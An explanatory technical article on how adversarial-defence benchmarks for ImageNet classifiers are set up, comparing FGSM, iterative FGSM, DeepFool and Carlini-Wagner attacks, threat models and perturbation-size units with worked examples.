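# Benchmarking adversarial defences on ImageNet with FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks in gray-box and black-box settings

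## What does a defence benchmark on ImageNet test, and what may the attacker know?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since about 2013 that ordinary networks have this weakness, and they have proposed many defences. They test a defence with a benchmark, in which they alter a set of images, feed them to the protected network and count how many it still labels correctly.

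In many of these benchmarks from 2017 on, experimenters took images from ImageNet, a large public collection, and altered them with four standard attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The attacker either did not know the defence or did not have the network. Some defences scored well under these conditions. A good score may show that the network withstands attack, or only that the attacker targeted something other than the defended network. To tell which, one has to look at how the experimenters set up the test.

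### The images and the network

ImageNet began as an attempt to collect photographs for most English nouns, and by August 2014 it held about 14.2 million labelled images. Benchmarks use a smaller set, which the organisers of a yearly recognition contest drew from ImageNet and added to. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this set, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. Each image has one label, confirmed by a vote of paid online workers. The organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. Because outsiders cannot score the test images themselves, work on defences uses the validation images, which some papers call test images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked all 50,000 of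 them in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, while Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) drew 1,000 at random for *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*.

ResNet-50, which is used repeatedly in these comparisons, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. It returns 1,000 logits, one raw score for each class. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

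The loss measures how wrong that answer is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss on the training images. An attacker instead changes the image to increase the loss, guided by the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the 150,528 pixel values rises. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient in one backward pass through the network.

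An attacker can change all the pixel values at once, so each needs to change only a little. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reprints the best-known example, from the paper that introduced FGSM. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Kurakin and colleagues point out that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation.

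An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. ImageNet is a harder and more realistic test than the small-image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels) (image sizes from Carlini and Wagner, 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). But 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so an untargeted attack can succeed by getting one breed of sled dog labelled as another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added an attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) chose their ImageNet targets at random in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

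### One cell of a benchmark

Each accuracy in a benchmark table depends on four things: the attack, the perturbation budget (the largest change the attacker may make to an image), what the attacker knows, and the network together with its defence. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) reports one such comparison, and later ones followed much of its design.

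The experimenters run an untargeted DeepFool attack against an ordinary ResNet-50. The average normalised L2-dissimilarity is 0.06, which means that the perturbation's L2 norm is about 6% of the image's. They then test the attacked images on a second ResNet-50, which they trained on transformed images. Before reaching this network, the images pass through three transformations. Cropping takes random sections of the picture, and the network's predictions for them are averaged. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits the rest. Quilting reassembles the image from small patches of clean photographs. The attacker has neither the second network's weights nor any knowledge of the transformations. The defended system's accuracy is 67.11% under this attack and 72.14% without an attack.

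By these two figures, DeepFool lowered the system's accuracy by five percentage points when the attacker did not have the retrained network's weights. Guo and colleagues also ran DeepFool at the same budget with an attacker who had those weights. Accuracy with the same three transformations combined was then 51.51%, almost sixteen points lower than when the attacker lacked the weights. Even this attacker did not know how the images would be transformed before they reached the network.

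### What a defender can keep secret

Security researchers call the conditions of such a test a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks settles the goal, and the budget settles most of the capabilities. Knowledge is harder to pin down, because the customary words for it (white-box, gray-box, black-box) mean different things in different papers. Athalye and colleagues declined to define them yet again and listed what a defender might reveal or hold back. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of what attackers in the literature know, sort much the same items under model, data, training and defence. Between them the two lists cover the following:

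- the architecture, that is, the type and layout of the network's layers;
- the weights, without which nobody can compute the exact input gradient;
- the training data and training procedure, with which an attacker can build a stand-in for the network (on ImageNet the images are public, so this is rarely much of a secret);
- the defence, including settings such as the strength of a JPEG compression;
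- the random draws that a defence makes at test time, such as which pixels it drops, where the attacker may know the distribution but not the outcome;
- query access, meaning whether the attacker may submit images and see the answer, and whether that answer contains all the scores or only the top label.

Not every item on the list is a reasonable secret. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions: the defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws anew for each image meet both conditions. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The defence method itself should count as public, under a rule of cryptography that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs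 in 1883. The later case against testing with attackers who ignore the defence is based on this rule.

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, and lacks only the random draws. A gray-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights but not the defence around them. A black-box attacker does not know the weights of the network under test. Papers use these labels differently. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's gradients but is unaware of the defence, while *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, uses an attacker who has the architecture but not the weights as its example of "grey-box".

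### Two gray-box tests and two black-box tests

Let *g* be the transformation that serves as the defence, *h* an ordinary network, and *r* a network that the experimenters retrained on transformed images. For an image *x*, a protected system computes *h*(*g*(*x*)) or *r*(*g*(*x*)).

In one of their two kinds of gray-box test, Guo and colleagues added the defence after the network was trained. The attacker computes adversarial images against *h*, which then pass through *g* before reaching the same *h*. A low score can have two causes. The transformation may fail to remove the perturbation, or it may remove it but produce a kind of image that was absent from the network's training data. Guo and colleagues suspected that the second cause affected their own results, where cropping did best, because their ResNet-50 had been trained on randomly cropped images and on none of the other transformations.

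In the other gray-box test, the experimenters first retrain the network on transformed images so that it is familiar with them. The attacker receives the retrained network *r*, including its weights, and computes adversarial images against *r* alone, without the transformation that will be applied to its inputs at test time. Retraining also gives the attacker more information about the defence, because the defence has shaped the weights. The 51.51% above comes from this setting.

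Gray-box testing is still used. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes an earlier study of the same defence that applied it only at test time and left it out of the attack. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic for a compression standard whose design is public. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing is now more common in the field because it allows the strongest attacks.

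A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights, but can use a transfer attack. Kurakin and colleagues recount the early finding behind it, that an image that fools one network often fools another. The attacker takes or trains a source network, computes images against it with any gradient-based method, and submits them to the tested network. The 67.11% in the example is a transfer result between two networks with the same architecture but different weights. Guo and colleagues also tried the same ResNet-50 images on networks with other architectures, including DenseNet-169 and Inception-v4.

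The attacker can instead query the target network repeatedly, altering the image after each answer, and needs no source network. Dong and colleagues separate score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the probabilities, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the predicted class. With scores, the attacker can estimate the input gradient by changing a pixel value slightly and observing how the output changes. Changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries for a single image at ResNet-50's input size, so some of the attacks in their benchmark change many pixels together in random directions and combine the results. The task is harder still with labels alone. The first decision-based attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps along the boundary between right and wrong answers, moving towards the original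 image.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) is a current example of the query setting. It tests a defence that rescales the logits before the system returns them. The attacker knows which defence is used and how it works, but not the scaling factor, and may make up to 10,000 queries. The tests use 1,000 validation images and a ResNet-50 whose weights come from a public software library. Anyone could download those weights, so the attacker lacks them only because the rules of the experiment say so.

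| Setting | What the attacker computes images against | What the benchmark then tests | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | the whole protected system, *h*(*g*(*x*)) or *r*(*g*(*x*)) | the same system | the random draws |
| Gray-box, defence added at test time | *h*(*x*) | *h*(*g*(*x*)) | the defence |
| Gray-box, retrained network | *r*(*x*) | *r*(*g*(*x*)) | the transformation |
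| Black-box, transfer (as in Guo and colleagues) | *h*(*x*), the source network | *r*(*g*(*x*)), or a network of another design | the weights and the defence |
| Black-box, queries (as in *Random Logit Scaling*) | the answers of the protected system | the same system | the weights and the scaling factor |

Gray-box attackers rank only partly between white-box and black-box attackers, despite the name. Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank one kind of knowledge above another if an attacker who has the first can work out the second. Knowing all the scores, for instance, ranks above knowing the top label, because the scores reveal the label but not the reverse. The white-box attacker comes out on top in any such ranking, and Carlini and colleagues accordingly hold that robustness in a white-box test implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the other way round. A gray-box attacker and one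 who sends queries to a known defence can't be ranked this way, because each knows something the other cannot derive. The gray-box attacker has exact gradients of the bare network, which the defender will never use without its transformation, while the attacker with queries has only estimates, but of the system under test.

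## How do FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner find their perturbations?

The four standard attacks each use the input gradient differently to change an image, and they are easiest to follow on a classifier small enough to work through by hand.

Take an image with only two pixel values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier that computes the score

*s* = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 2.5

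The classifier outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image (0.5, 0.5) shows a cat and has a score of 1, so the attacker has to lower the score by 1. How much the image must change depends on the L2 length of the weights (3, 4), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and on the sum of their absolute values, which is 3 + 4 = 7.

### FGSM: one signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

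*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *L* is the loss, *y* the true label and ∇ₓ*L* the input gradient. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value up or down by *ε*. The L-infinity distance between the original and perturbed images is then *ε*.

In the example, the loss for the label "cat" rises as the score falls. The loss gradient points along (−3, −4), so its signs are (−1, −1). Both pixel values therefore drop by *ε*, which lowers the score by 7*ε*. The score reaches zero at *ε* = 1/7, or 0.143, where the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.202. No perturbation with a smaller L-infinity size can reach the boundary, because both pixels already move as far as the limit allows in the direction that lowers the score.

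The effect grows with the number of pixels. If a linear classifier has *n* weights of average size *m*, a signed step changes the score by *εmn*, but no pixel changes by more than *ε*. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this step with *ε* = 0.25 to a linear classifier that separates threes from sevens in MNIST, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

For ResNet-50, *n* is 150,528, which helps explain why random noise does so little damage. If each pixel moves up or down by *ε* at random, most of the effects on the score cancel out. For a linear classifier with weights of equal size, a signed step changes the score about 388 (√150,528) times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same size. With only two pixels, the factor is 1.4.

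A signed step is longer than necessary in L2 distance because it changes every pixel by the same amount, including those that hardly matter. In the two-pixel example, it is about 1% longer than the minimum (0.202 against 0.200). If 1% of the pixels carried nearly all the weight, it would be about ten times as long as necessary.

### Iterative FGSM: repeated steps inside a budget

In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so a direction that is right at the original image may be wrong a short distance away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient before each one:

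*x*₀ = *x*,  *x*ₙ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₙ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₙ, *y*)))

If a pixel value moves more than *ε* from the original or leaves the range from 0 to 255, the Clip function resets it to the nearest permitted value. They set the step *α* to 1 on this scale and the number of steps to the smaller of *ε* + 4 and 1.25*ε*, which gives 10 steps for *ε* = 8 and 20 for *ε* = 16. That is enough steps to change a pixel by the full *ε* with a moderate amount of computation. Guo and colleagues printed the formula without clipping to *ε*, so in their version the step size and the number of steps together limit the perturbation.

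Repeating the FGSM step gains nothing on the linear classifier, because the gradient's signs are (−1, −1) everywhere and many small steps end where one large step would. The two attacks differ when the classifier is nonlinear. Many units in a network such as ResNet-50 output zero until their input passes a threshold, then rise linearly. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its gradient changes wherever a unit switches on or off.

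Suppose that such a unit switches on in the two-pixel classifier once *x*₂ has dropped by 0.05, and that lowering *x*₂ further then raises the score by 4 per unit instead of reducing it. FGSM with *ε* = 0.3 now ends at a score of 0.9, and the label is still "cat". A larger *ε* raises the score further. The lowest score that one signed step can reach is 0.65, at *ε* = 0.05, so FGSM fails at every budget. Iterative FGSM with steps of 0.02 recomputes the gradient at each step, so it keeps *x*₂ close to the turning point while *x*₁ continues to fall. After 15 steps, *x*₁ is down by 0.30 and the score is −0.06.

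Similarly, on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at their smallest budget, *ε* = 2, but accuracy then stayed about level until *ε* = 32. It approached zero only near *ε* = 128, when people could no longer recognise the images either. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports FGSM error rates of 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32. Iterative FGSM reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at budgets below 48. On samples of 102 images at *ε* = 16, the network labelled 36.3% correctly after FGSM, 28.4% after iterative FGSM, and 1.0% after the iterative attack that aims at the least likely class.

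Targeted attacks need more precision, and a single step rarely achieves it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) searched for any *ε*, however large, at which FGSM would make Inception v3 return a randomly chosen label. The search succeeded for 2% of cases, against 99% for iterative FGSM. When any wrong label counted, FGSM succeeded on all 1,000 images at an average *ε* of only 0.004, about one intensity level in an 8-bit image. Carlini and Wagner searched for a working *ε* for each image separately, whereas Kurakin and colleagues applied one *ε* to all, so this result need not contradict the plateau that Kurakin and colleagues measured.

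A defence can also make one-step attacks fail without making the network robust. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), another survey, describes networks trained on FGSM images that withstood white-box attacks better than black-box ones, although a white-box attacker knows more. The survey attributes this to gradient masking, in which the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. RAND-FGSM gets round this by adding a random step to the update. A high score against FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the defence makes the loss highly curved around each image.

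### DeepFool: projection onto the nearest boundary

FGSM requires the attacker to choose *ε* in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, instead set out to find the smallest L2 change that alters the label. For a linear classifier with weights *w* and score *s*, geometry gives the exact answer, which is to go straight to the boundary at a right angle:

*δ* = −(*s* / ‖*w*‖₂²) · *w*

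In the example, *δ* = −(1/25) · (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 1/5 = 0.20 and points in the opposite direction to (0.6, 0.8). DeepFool finds it in one step. Its perturbation is smaller than FGSM's by L2 distance (0.200 against 0.202) but larger by L-infinity distance (0.160 against 0.143). The two attacks are closely related. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues adapted DeepFool to L-infinity distance, the formula became a signed step of length |*s*| / ‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that length is 1/7, which gives the same step as FGSM, except that DeepFool calculates the length itself.

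A deep network with many classes has many boundaries, and they are curved. DeepFool treats each of them as flat near the current image and proceeds as follows:

1. For every other class, compute the gap between its logit and that of the original class, and the gradient of this gap.
2. Divide the size of the gap by the L2 length of its gradient, which gives an estimated distance to the boundary with that class.
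3. Move the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new position.

The procedure tends to end exactly on a boundary, so the last step multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to move the image across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three rounds. They note that the method is greedy, since each round moves toward the boundary that looks nearest from the current position, and that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible perturbation.

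DeepFool's perturbations on ImageNet were very small. Their average normalised L2-dissimilarity was 0.0027 for the network CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, compared with 0.035 and 0.047 for FGSM. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the experimenters chose a single *ε* for FGSM that was large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. Many images therefore received a larger change than necessary, while DeepFool fitted the size to each image.

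Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that measuring robustness with FGSM can be misleading. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images and estimated after each round of training how large a perturbation it could withstand. FGSM gave a higher estimate of the gain in robustness than DeepFool did. It also missed a drop in robustness after the first round that was visible in the DeepFool estimate.

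### Carlini-Wagner: a trade-off between size and error

The first attack on deep networks, which Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013, was an optimisation. It minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared length and the loss for a chosen wrong label, and it tried many weightings. Carlini and Wagner kept this plan and tested alternatives for each of its parts. Their L2 attack minimises

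‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* · *m*(*x* + *δ*)

with

*m*(*x*′) = max( max{*Z*ᵢ(*x*′) : *i* ≠ *t*} − *Z*ₜ(*x*′), −*κ* )

*Z*ᵢ is the logit of class *i*, and *t* is the target class. The term *m* measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit. It reaches zero when the two are equal, and with *κ* = 0 it can't go lower, so the optimiser gains nothing by increasing the target's logit further. The constant *c* sets how much perturbation the attacker will accept for a given reduction in *m*. In the untargeted version that Guo and colleagues used, *m* measures how far the logit of the network's original label is above the largest other logit.

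In the two-pixel example, this lead is the score. A perturbation of length *d* along −(0.6, 0.8) leaves a score of 1 − 5*d*, so the attack minimises *d*² + *c* · max(1 − 5*d*, 0). With *c* = 0.04, the best length is 0.1 and the score is still 0.5, so the attack fails because the objective puts too much weight on keeping the perturbation small. From *c* = 0.08 upwards, the best length is 0.2, the same as DeepFool's. Carlini-Wagner takes many small steps to approach this length, whereas DeepFool calculates it.

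Nobody can work out the right *c* for a deep network beforehand. If it is too large, the first steps move towards the wrong label by the easiest route, regardless of the length of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore use 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest *c* that works. Each round runs 10,000 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent. In a test on MNIST, the smallest working *c* gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time. Guo and colleagues used one fixed constant and 100 steps.

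The attack also keeps the result a valid image in two ways. It writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(*v*) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any *v*, and optimises *v*. At the end, it rounds the pixel values to the 256 levels of a normal image file. Carlini and Wagner found that their perturbations were so small that this rounding could weaken the attack. Where it did, they changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

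The choice of logits for *m* affects the size of the perturbations. Carlini and Wagner tried seven ways of expressing "the network returns the target label". The best gave perturbations about a third as long as those from cross-entropy, which was the worst of the seven and the usual choice until then. Cross-entropy passes through the softmax, which is nearly flat where the network is confident. They measured its average gradient as about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of *c* can balance the two terms.

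They demonstrated the consequences on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits nearly a hundred times larger. This pushed the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, leaving the older attacks without a gradient to use. The logit-based attack succeeded on every image. It needed longer perturbations than on ordinary networks (on average 2.2 against 1.76 on MNIST, and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10), so distillation made the networks slightly harder to fool, but much less so than the 0.5% figure had suggested.

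Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with their own version of DeepFool on ImageNet. Both attacks fooled Inception v3 on all 1,000 images, with an average L2 distance of 0.32 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.91 for DeepFool. On average, DeepFool's greedy steps ended nearly three times as far from the original image as necessary.

### Fixed budgets, smallest changes and the role of *κ*

FGSM and iterative FGSM are fixed-budget attacks. The attacker sets *ε*, and the attack raises the loss as far as it can within that limit. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner with *κ* = 0 are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes a wrong label. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that one run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, from which the experimenter can calculate accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget run gives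 accuracy at only one. Each distance is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation needed, because a better attack might find a smaller one.

| Attack | What the attacker fixes | Smallest successful perturbation in the linear example | L2 length | L-infinity size | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | budget *ε* | (−0.143, −0.143) | 0.202 | 0.143 | one gradient |
| Iterative FGSM | budget *ε* | (−0.143, −0.143) | 0.202 | 0.143 | 10 gradients at *ε* = 8, 20 at *ε* = 16 |
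| DeepFool | a wrong label | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.200 | 0.160 | usually under three rounds, with one gradient per class in each |
| Carlini-Wagner, *κ* = 0 | a wrong label | approaches (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.200 | 0.160 | up to 200,000 gradients |

For a benchmark of defences, the most important difference between the attacks is how far past the decision boundary they move the image. A minimum-norm attack stops just past it. In the example, DeepFool's factor of 1.02 leaves a score of −0.02, so removing 5% of the perturbation raises the score to about 0.03 and restores the label "cat". FGSM uses its full budget of *ε* = 0.25 and ends at a score of −0.75, so a disturbance would have to remove 43% of the perturbation to restore the label.

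An input-transformation defence, such as JPEG compression or cropping, is a disturbance of this kind. It needs to undo only a little of a minimum-norm perturbation to restore the correct label, provided that it leaves the rest of the image intact. Defences can therefore score well against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in a gray-box test merely because these attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An attacker who knew about the transformation would have used a larger perturbation to leave a margin.

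The parameter *κ* provides such a margin. With *κ* above zero, the term *m* continues to fall until the target leads every other class by *κ*. In the linear example, the perturbation then has a length of (1 + *κ*)/5. With *κ* = 1 the length is 0.4, twice the minimum, and a disturbance would have to remove half of the perturbation to restore the label. With *κ* = 2 the length is 0.6, and the disturbance would have to remove two thirds. A larger *κ* therefore makes the result safer but the perturbation larger. Since *κ* is a difference between logits, its effect depends on the network's logit scale. A lead of 20 is large for an ordinary MNIST network but small for a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner raised *κ* from 0 to 40 mainly to help their images transfer from one network to another.

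Guo and colleagues left *κ* at 0 and multiplied the finished perturbation by a constant to reach larger sizes. On a linear classifier, this has the same effect as raising *κ*. On a deep network, it moves the image further in the direction the optimiser found for a smaller perturbation, which may not be the best direction for a larger one.

Whether a perturbation survives depends on more than its distance from the boundary. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, photographed them with a phone and passed the photographs to the network. At *ε* = 16, of the images that had fooled the network before printing, it now labelled 12.5% correctly for FGSM, 40.4% for iterative FGSM and 72.2% for the least-likely-class attack. In a further test they applied blur, noise and JPEG compression by computer, and for the iterative attacks this share reached 80–90% in some cases. All these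 attacks had the same budget, so the budget can't explain why the iterative ones were more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce finer patterns that depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which a camera easily destroys.

They then repeated the photograph test with images that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. These survived better for FGSM, but for iterative FGSM the share of restored labels rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. Each sample had only 102 images, but the rise also appeared at *ε* = 8, 4 and 2. A wide margin on the undefended network therefore doesn't guarantee that an adversarial image will survive a transformation the attack didn't account for, and raising *κ* can't fully replace knowledge of the defence.

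### Costs, PGD and the minimum-norm attacks in use now

The attacks differ greatly in how much computation they need. FGSM needs one backward pass, which made it fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to generate new adversarial examples throughout training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed DeepFool at 510 milliseconds per image on CaffeNet and 800 on GoogLeNet, about ten times as long as FGSM on the same graphics card. As published, DeepFool needs a gradient for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in every round, but an implementation can use only the highest-scoring classes. Carlini and Wagner thought exact timings would be unfair because they had optimised some programs more than others. They estimated that their attacks were about 10 times slower than iterative FGSM and 10 to 100 times slower than other earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, though none took more than a few minutes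 per image. In 2025, Fox and colleagues still described Carlini-Wagner as stronger than FGSM and as needing more computation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard fixed-budget attack today, extends iterative FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes every fixed-budget attack as an attempt to find the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss. FGSM takes a single gradient step. PGD takes repeated steps and after each one projects the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this projection is the clip of Kurakin and colleagues, so the individual steps are identical to those of iterative FGSM. PGD mainly adds a random starting point within the budget, and the attacker can run it many times from different points and keep the result with the highest loss. A random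 start also helps against a network whose gradient is misleading only at the original image.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD's results depend on where it starts by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from small images and from networks whose gradients an attacker can use. It does not cover the gray-box case, where PGD finds an image with a high loss on the bare network, but the image's effect after a transformation is as uncertain as with iterative FGSM.

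Minimum-norm attacks have since moved closer to PGD. Scionis and colleagues assembled seven now in use, including none of the four attacks from the 2017 comparisons. Two of the seven, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) and a new variant of PGD called APGD_min, don't use Carlini and Wagner's search for *c*. APGD_min takes projected gradient steps inside a radius that it adjusts for each image. The radius shrinks below the best distance found so far when the image fools the network, and grows otherwise. The starting radius is estimated much as in DeepFool, by dividing the gap to the boundary by the size of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, it would be 1/5 for L2 distance and 1/7 for L-infinity distance.

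These attacks also need far less computation than the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Scionis and colleagues allow each run 500 steps, or 1,000 passes through the network if forward and backward passes count separately. Carlini and Wagner's full search takes 400,000 passes by the same count. An experimenter can therefore run several of the faster attacks on each image and keep the smallest perturbation they find.

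## How is the size of a perturbation set, and how is accuracy counted?

FGSM limits the change to each pixel value, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for a change with a small total length. To compare defences against all four attacks at equal strength, an experimenter has to measure every perturbation in the same unit. Papers on ImageNet use four units and several ways of counting correct answers, so a result such as "60% at 0.06" means little unless the reader knows which unit and counting method the paper used.

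### Four units of size

Call the perturbation *δ* = *x*′ − *x*, and let *n* be the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for ResNet-50. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the units are:

- L-infinity distance, ‖*δ*‖∞ = max |*δ*ᵢ|, the largest change to any single value;
- L2 distance, ‖*δ*‖₂ = √(*δ*₁² + … + *δ*ₙ²), the Euclidean length of the whole change;
- root-mean-square (RMS) distortion, ‖*δ*‖₂ / √*n*, a kind of average change per value;
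- normalised L2-dissimilarity, ‖*δ*‖₂ / ‖*x*‖₂, averaged over the test images.

L-infinity budgets are usually written as fractions of 255, the highest pixel value in an ordinary image file. The usual ImageNet budget today, 4/255, lets the attacker change each value by up to four levels, or 0.0157 on a 0-to-1 scale. Kurakin and colleagues omit the denominator, so their *ε* = 16 means 16/255. They went no higher in their photograph experiments because people see a perturbation of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

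L2 distance depends on image size. If every value changes by 4/255, the L2 distance is 6.1 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 8.1 for one of 299 by 299, the input size of Inception v3. The RMS distortion is 4/255 in both cases. Scionis and colleagues use an L2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet, which at 224 by 224 pixels is an RMS distortion of about 2/255.

Normalised L2-dissimilarity equals the RMS of the perturbation divided by the RMS of the image, because √*n* cancels. It therefore doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it does depend on brightness. Changing every value by 4/255 gives a dissimilarity of 0.078 in a dark image with an RMS pixel value of 0.2, but 0.026 in a bright one with an RMS of 0.6.

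The perturbation size is also an average over images, not a cap on each. Guo and colleagues adjusted their attacks until the average was about 0.06, so some images may have changed by more. They raised *ε* for FGSM. For iterative FGSM and DeepFool, they fixed the number of rounds at ten and five, respectively, and enlarged the steps. 0.06 is more than 20 times what DeepFool needed on average in its inventors' ImageNet tests, though those tests used other networks. The benchmark therefore ran the minimum-norm attacks with far larger perturbations than they normally produce.

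### Converting one unit into another

Guo and colleagues give an example that links two of the units. They altered an image by iterative FGSM with *ε* = 0.03 and report a normalised L2-dissimilarity of 0.075. If every pixel value moved by the full 0.03, the RMS distortion is also 0.03, and the RMS pixel value of the image is 0.03 / 0.075 = 0.4. With that value, a normalised L2-dissimilarity of 0.06 corresponds to an RMS distortion of 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024, or about 6/255, and an RMS distortion of 4/255 corresponds to a normalised L2-dissimilarity of 0.0157 / 0.4, or roughly 0.04.

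| Every pixel value moves by | RMS distortion | L2 distance at 224 × 224 pixels | Normalised L2-dissimilarity if the image's RMS value is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.008 | 3.0 | 0.020 |
| 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 0.039 |
| 6/255 | 0.024 | 9.1 | 0.059 |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 12.2 | 0.078 |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 24.3 | 0.157 |

The conversion is rough because the 0.4 comes from a single image. For an image with an RMS value of 0.5, a normalised 0.06 would be nearly 8/255. The 0.03 is more plausibly the total change than the size of one step, although without clipping *ε* is formally the step size. Ten steps of 0.03 in the same direction would move a value by 0.3, and the image would then need an RMS value of 4 to produce 0.075, which is impossible because pixel values can't exceed 1.

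The assumption that every value moves by the full amount suits FGSM but not DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, which change some pixels much more than others. If an attack changed only 1% of the values, each by 0.24, the RMS distortion would also be 0.024, but the L-infinity distance would be 61/255. For an image with an RMS value of 0.4, a normalised distortion of 0.06 therefore corresponds to an L-infinity distance of at least 6/255, and a network that withstands every change up to 6/255 could still fail against an L2 attack at 0.06.

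A rough conversion can expose a misprint. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the transformations of Guo and colleagues, and they give the attack's RMS distortion budget as 0.05 in their text but 0.005 in their results table. The text also gives a normalised value of 0.01. Normalising divides the distortion by the image's RMS pixel value, which is at most 1, so the normalised value cannot be smaller than the distortion, which rules out 0.05. A distortion of 0.005 would imply an RMS pixel value of about 0.5, which is plausible. The difference matters for judging the attack, because 0.005 is little more than one level out of 255 and 0.05 is nearly thirteen.

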